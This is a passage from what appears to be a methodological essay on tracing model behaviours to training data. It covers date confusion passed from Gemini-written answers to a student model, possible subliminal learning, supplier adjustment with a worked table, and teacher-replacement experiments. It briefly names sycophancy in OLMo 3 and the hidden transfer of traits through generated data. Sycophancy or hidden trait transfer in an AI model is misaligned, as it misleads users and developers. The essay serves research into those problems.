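Tang and colleagues also found that several published Pythia models had started from the same parameters, though they were supposed to have started from different ones. They had to retrain two models to make a proper comparison. This is cryptic relatedness, and it would mislead a researcher who relied on the documentation.

The mixtures of answers provide better evidence about Gemini. The 734 date prompts mattered far more than any other 734, which suggests that the student learned from what the answers said about dates. If date confusion had spread mainly through hidden patterns in all of Gemini's text, the date prompts should have mattered about as much as any other set that size. But date confusion also persisted when the team dropped those prompts, so something in the other 9,266 answers could sustain it. Those answers may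 contain mild doubts about the date that the grader missed. That is a simpler explanation than subliminal learning, but the experiment doesn't rule out either.

### Whether to adjust, report or replace

Whether to adjust for the supplier depends on the decision the result is meant to inform. A developer deciding whether to delete forum text needs the supplier-adjusted failure rates, but one choosing between suppliers needs the whole difference in failure rates between them. In the second case, the researcher should adjust for the base model and safety steps if the customers chose these for their own reasons, but not for anything the supplier put in the text.

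Often both the feature and the rest of the source have an effect. Suppose that forum text adds 10 points to the failure rate and A's other text adds 20:

| Supplier | With forum text | Without forum text | Overall, with A at 80% forum text and B at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 12% |

The pooled gap for forum text is 22 points, of which 10 are caused by forum text itself and 12 come from the suppliers' other differences. The gap between suppliers is 26 points. Forum text accounts for 6 of these, because it is 60 percentage points more common at supplier A and adds 10 points to the failure rate. The other 20 points come from properties nobody has measured. The researcher should report both the 10-point effect of forum text and the 26-point difference between suppliers, because a single adjusted number would leave out one of them.

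If the feature hardly varies within sources, an insignificant adjusted result says almost nothing about it, and the researcher should turn to replacement.

When a model wrote the data, the researcher keeps the prompts fixed and trains one set of students on the suspected teacher's answers and another on a different teacher's. Each set needs several random seeds, and a third teacher helps show that the second isn't unusual. If the behaviour stays the same across teachers, the prompts or the base model are more likely causes. If it changes, the researcher can test a suspected subset of the data, and a random subset of the same size, using the four mixtures that DeepMind's team used.

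Another useful test is to replace the suspected answers with ones that avoid the subject, such as summaries that never comment on the date. If these remove the trait just as effectively as ordinary replacements, the original answers were needed for it. If only answers that treat the date as normal remove the trait, the student is learning something from those answers, and the developer should replace the old answers instead of filtering them out.

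Sometimes a behaviour varies with the teacher even though no subset of the data accounts for it, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3. The result to report is then the source, along with the prompts, the student model and the size of the difference. The developer can choose another teacher, or use several, while researchers look for the property that causes the behaviour.
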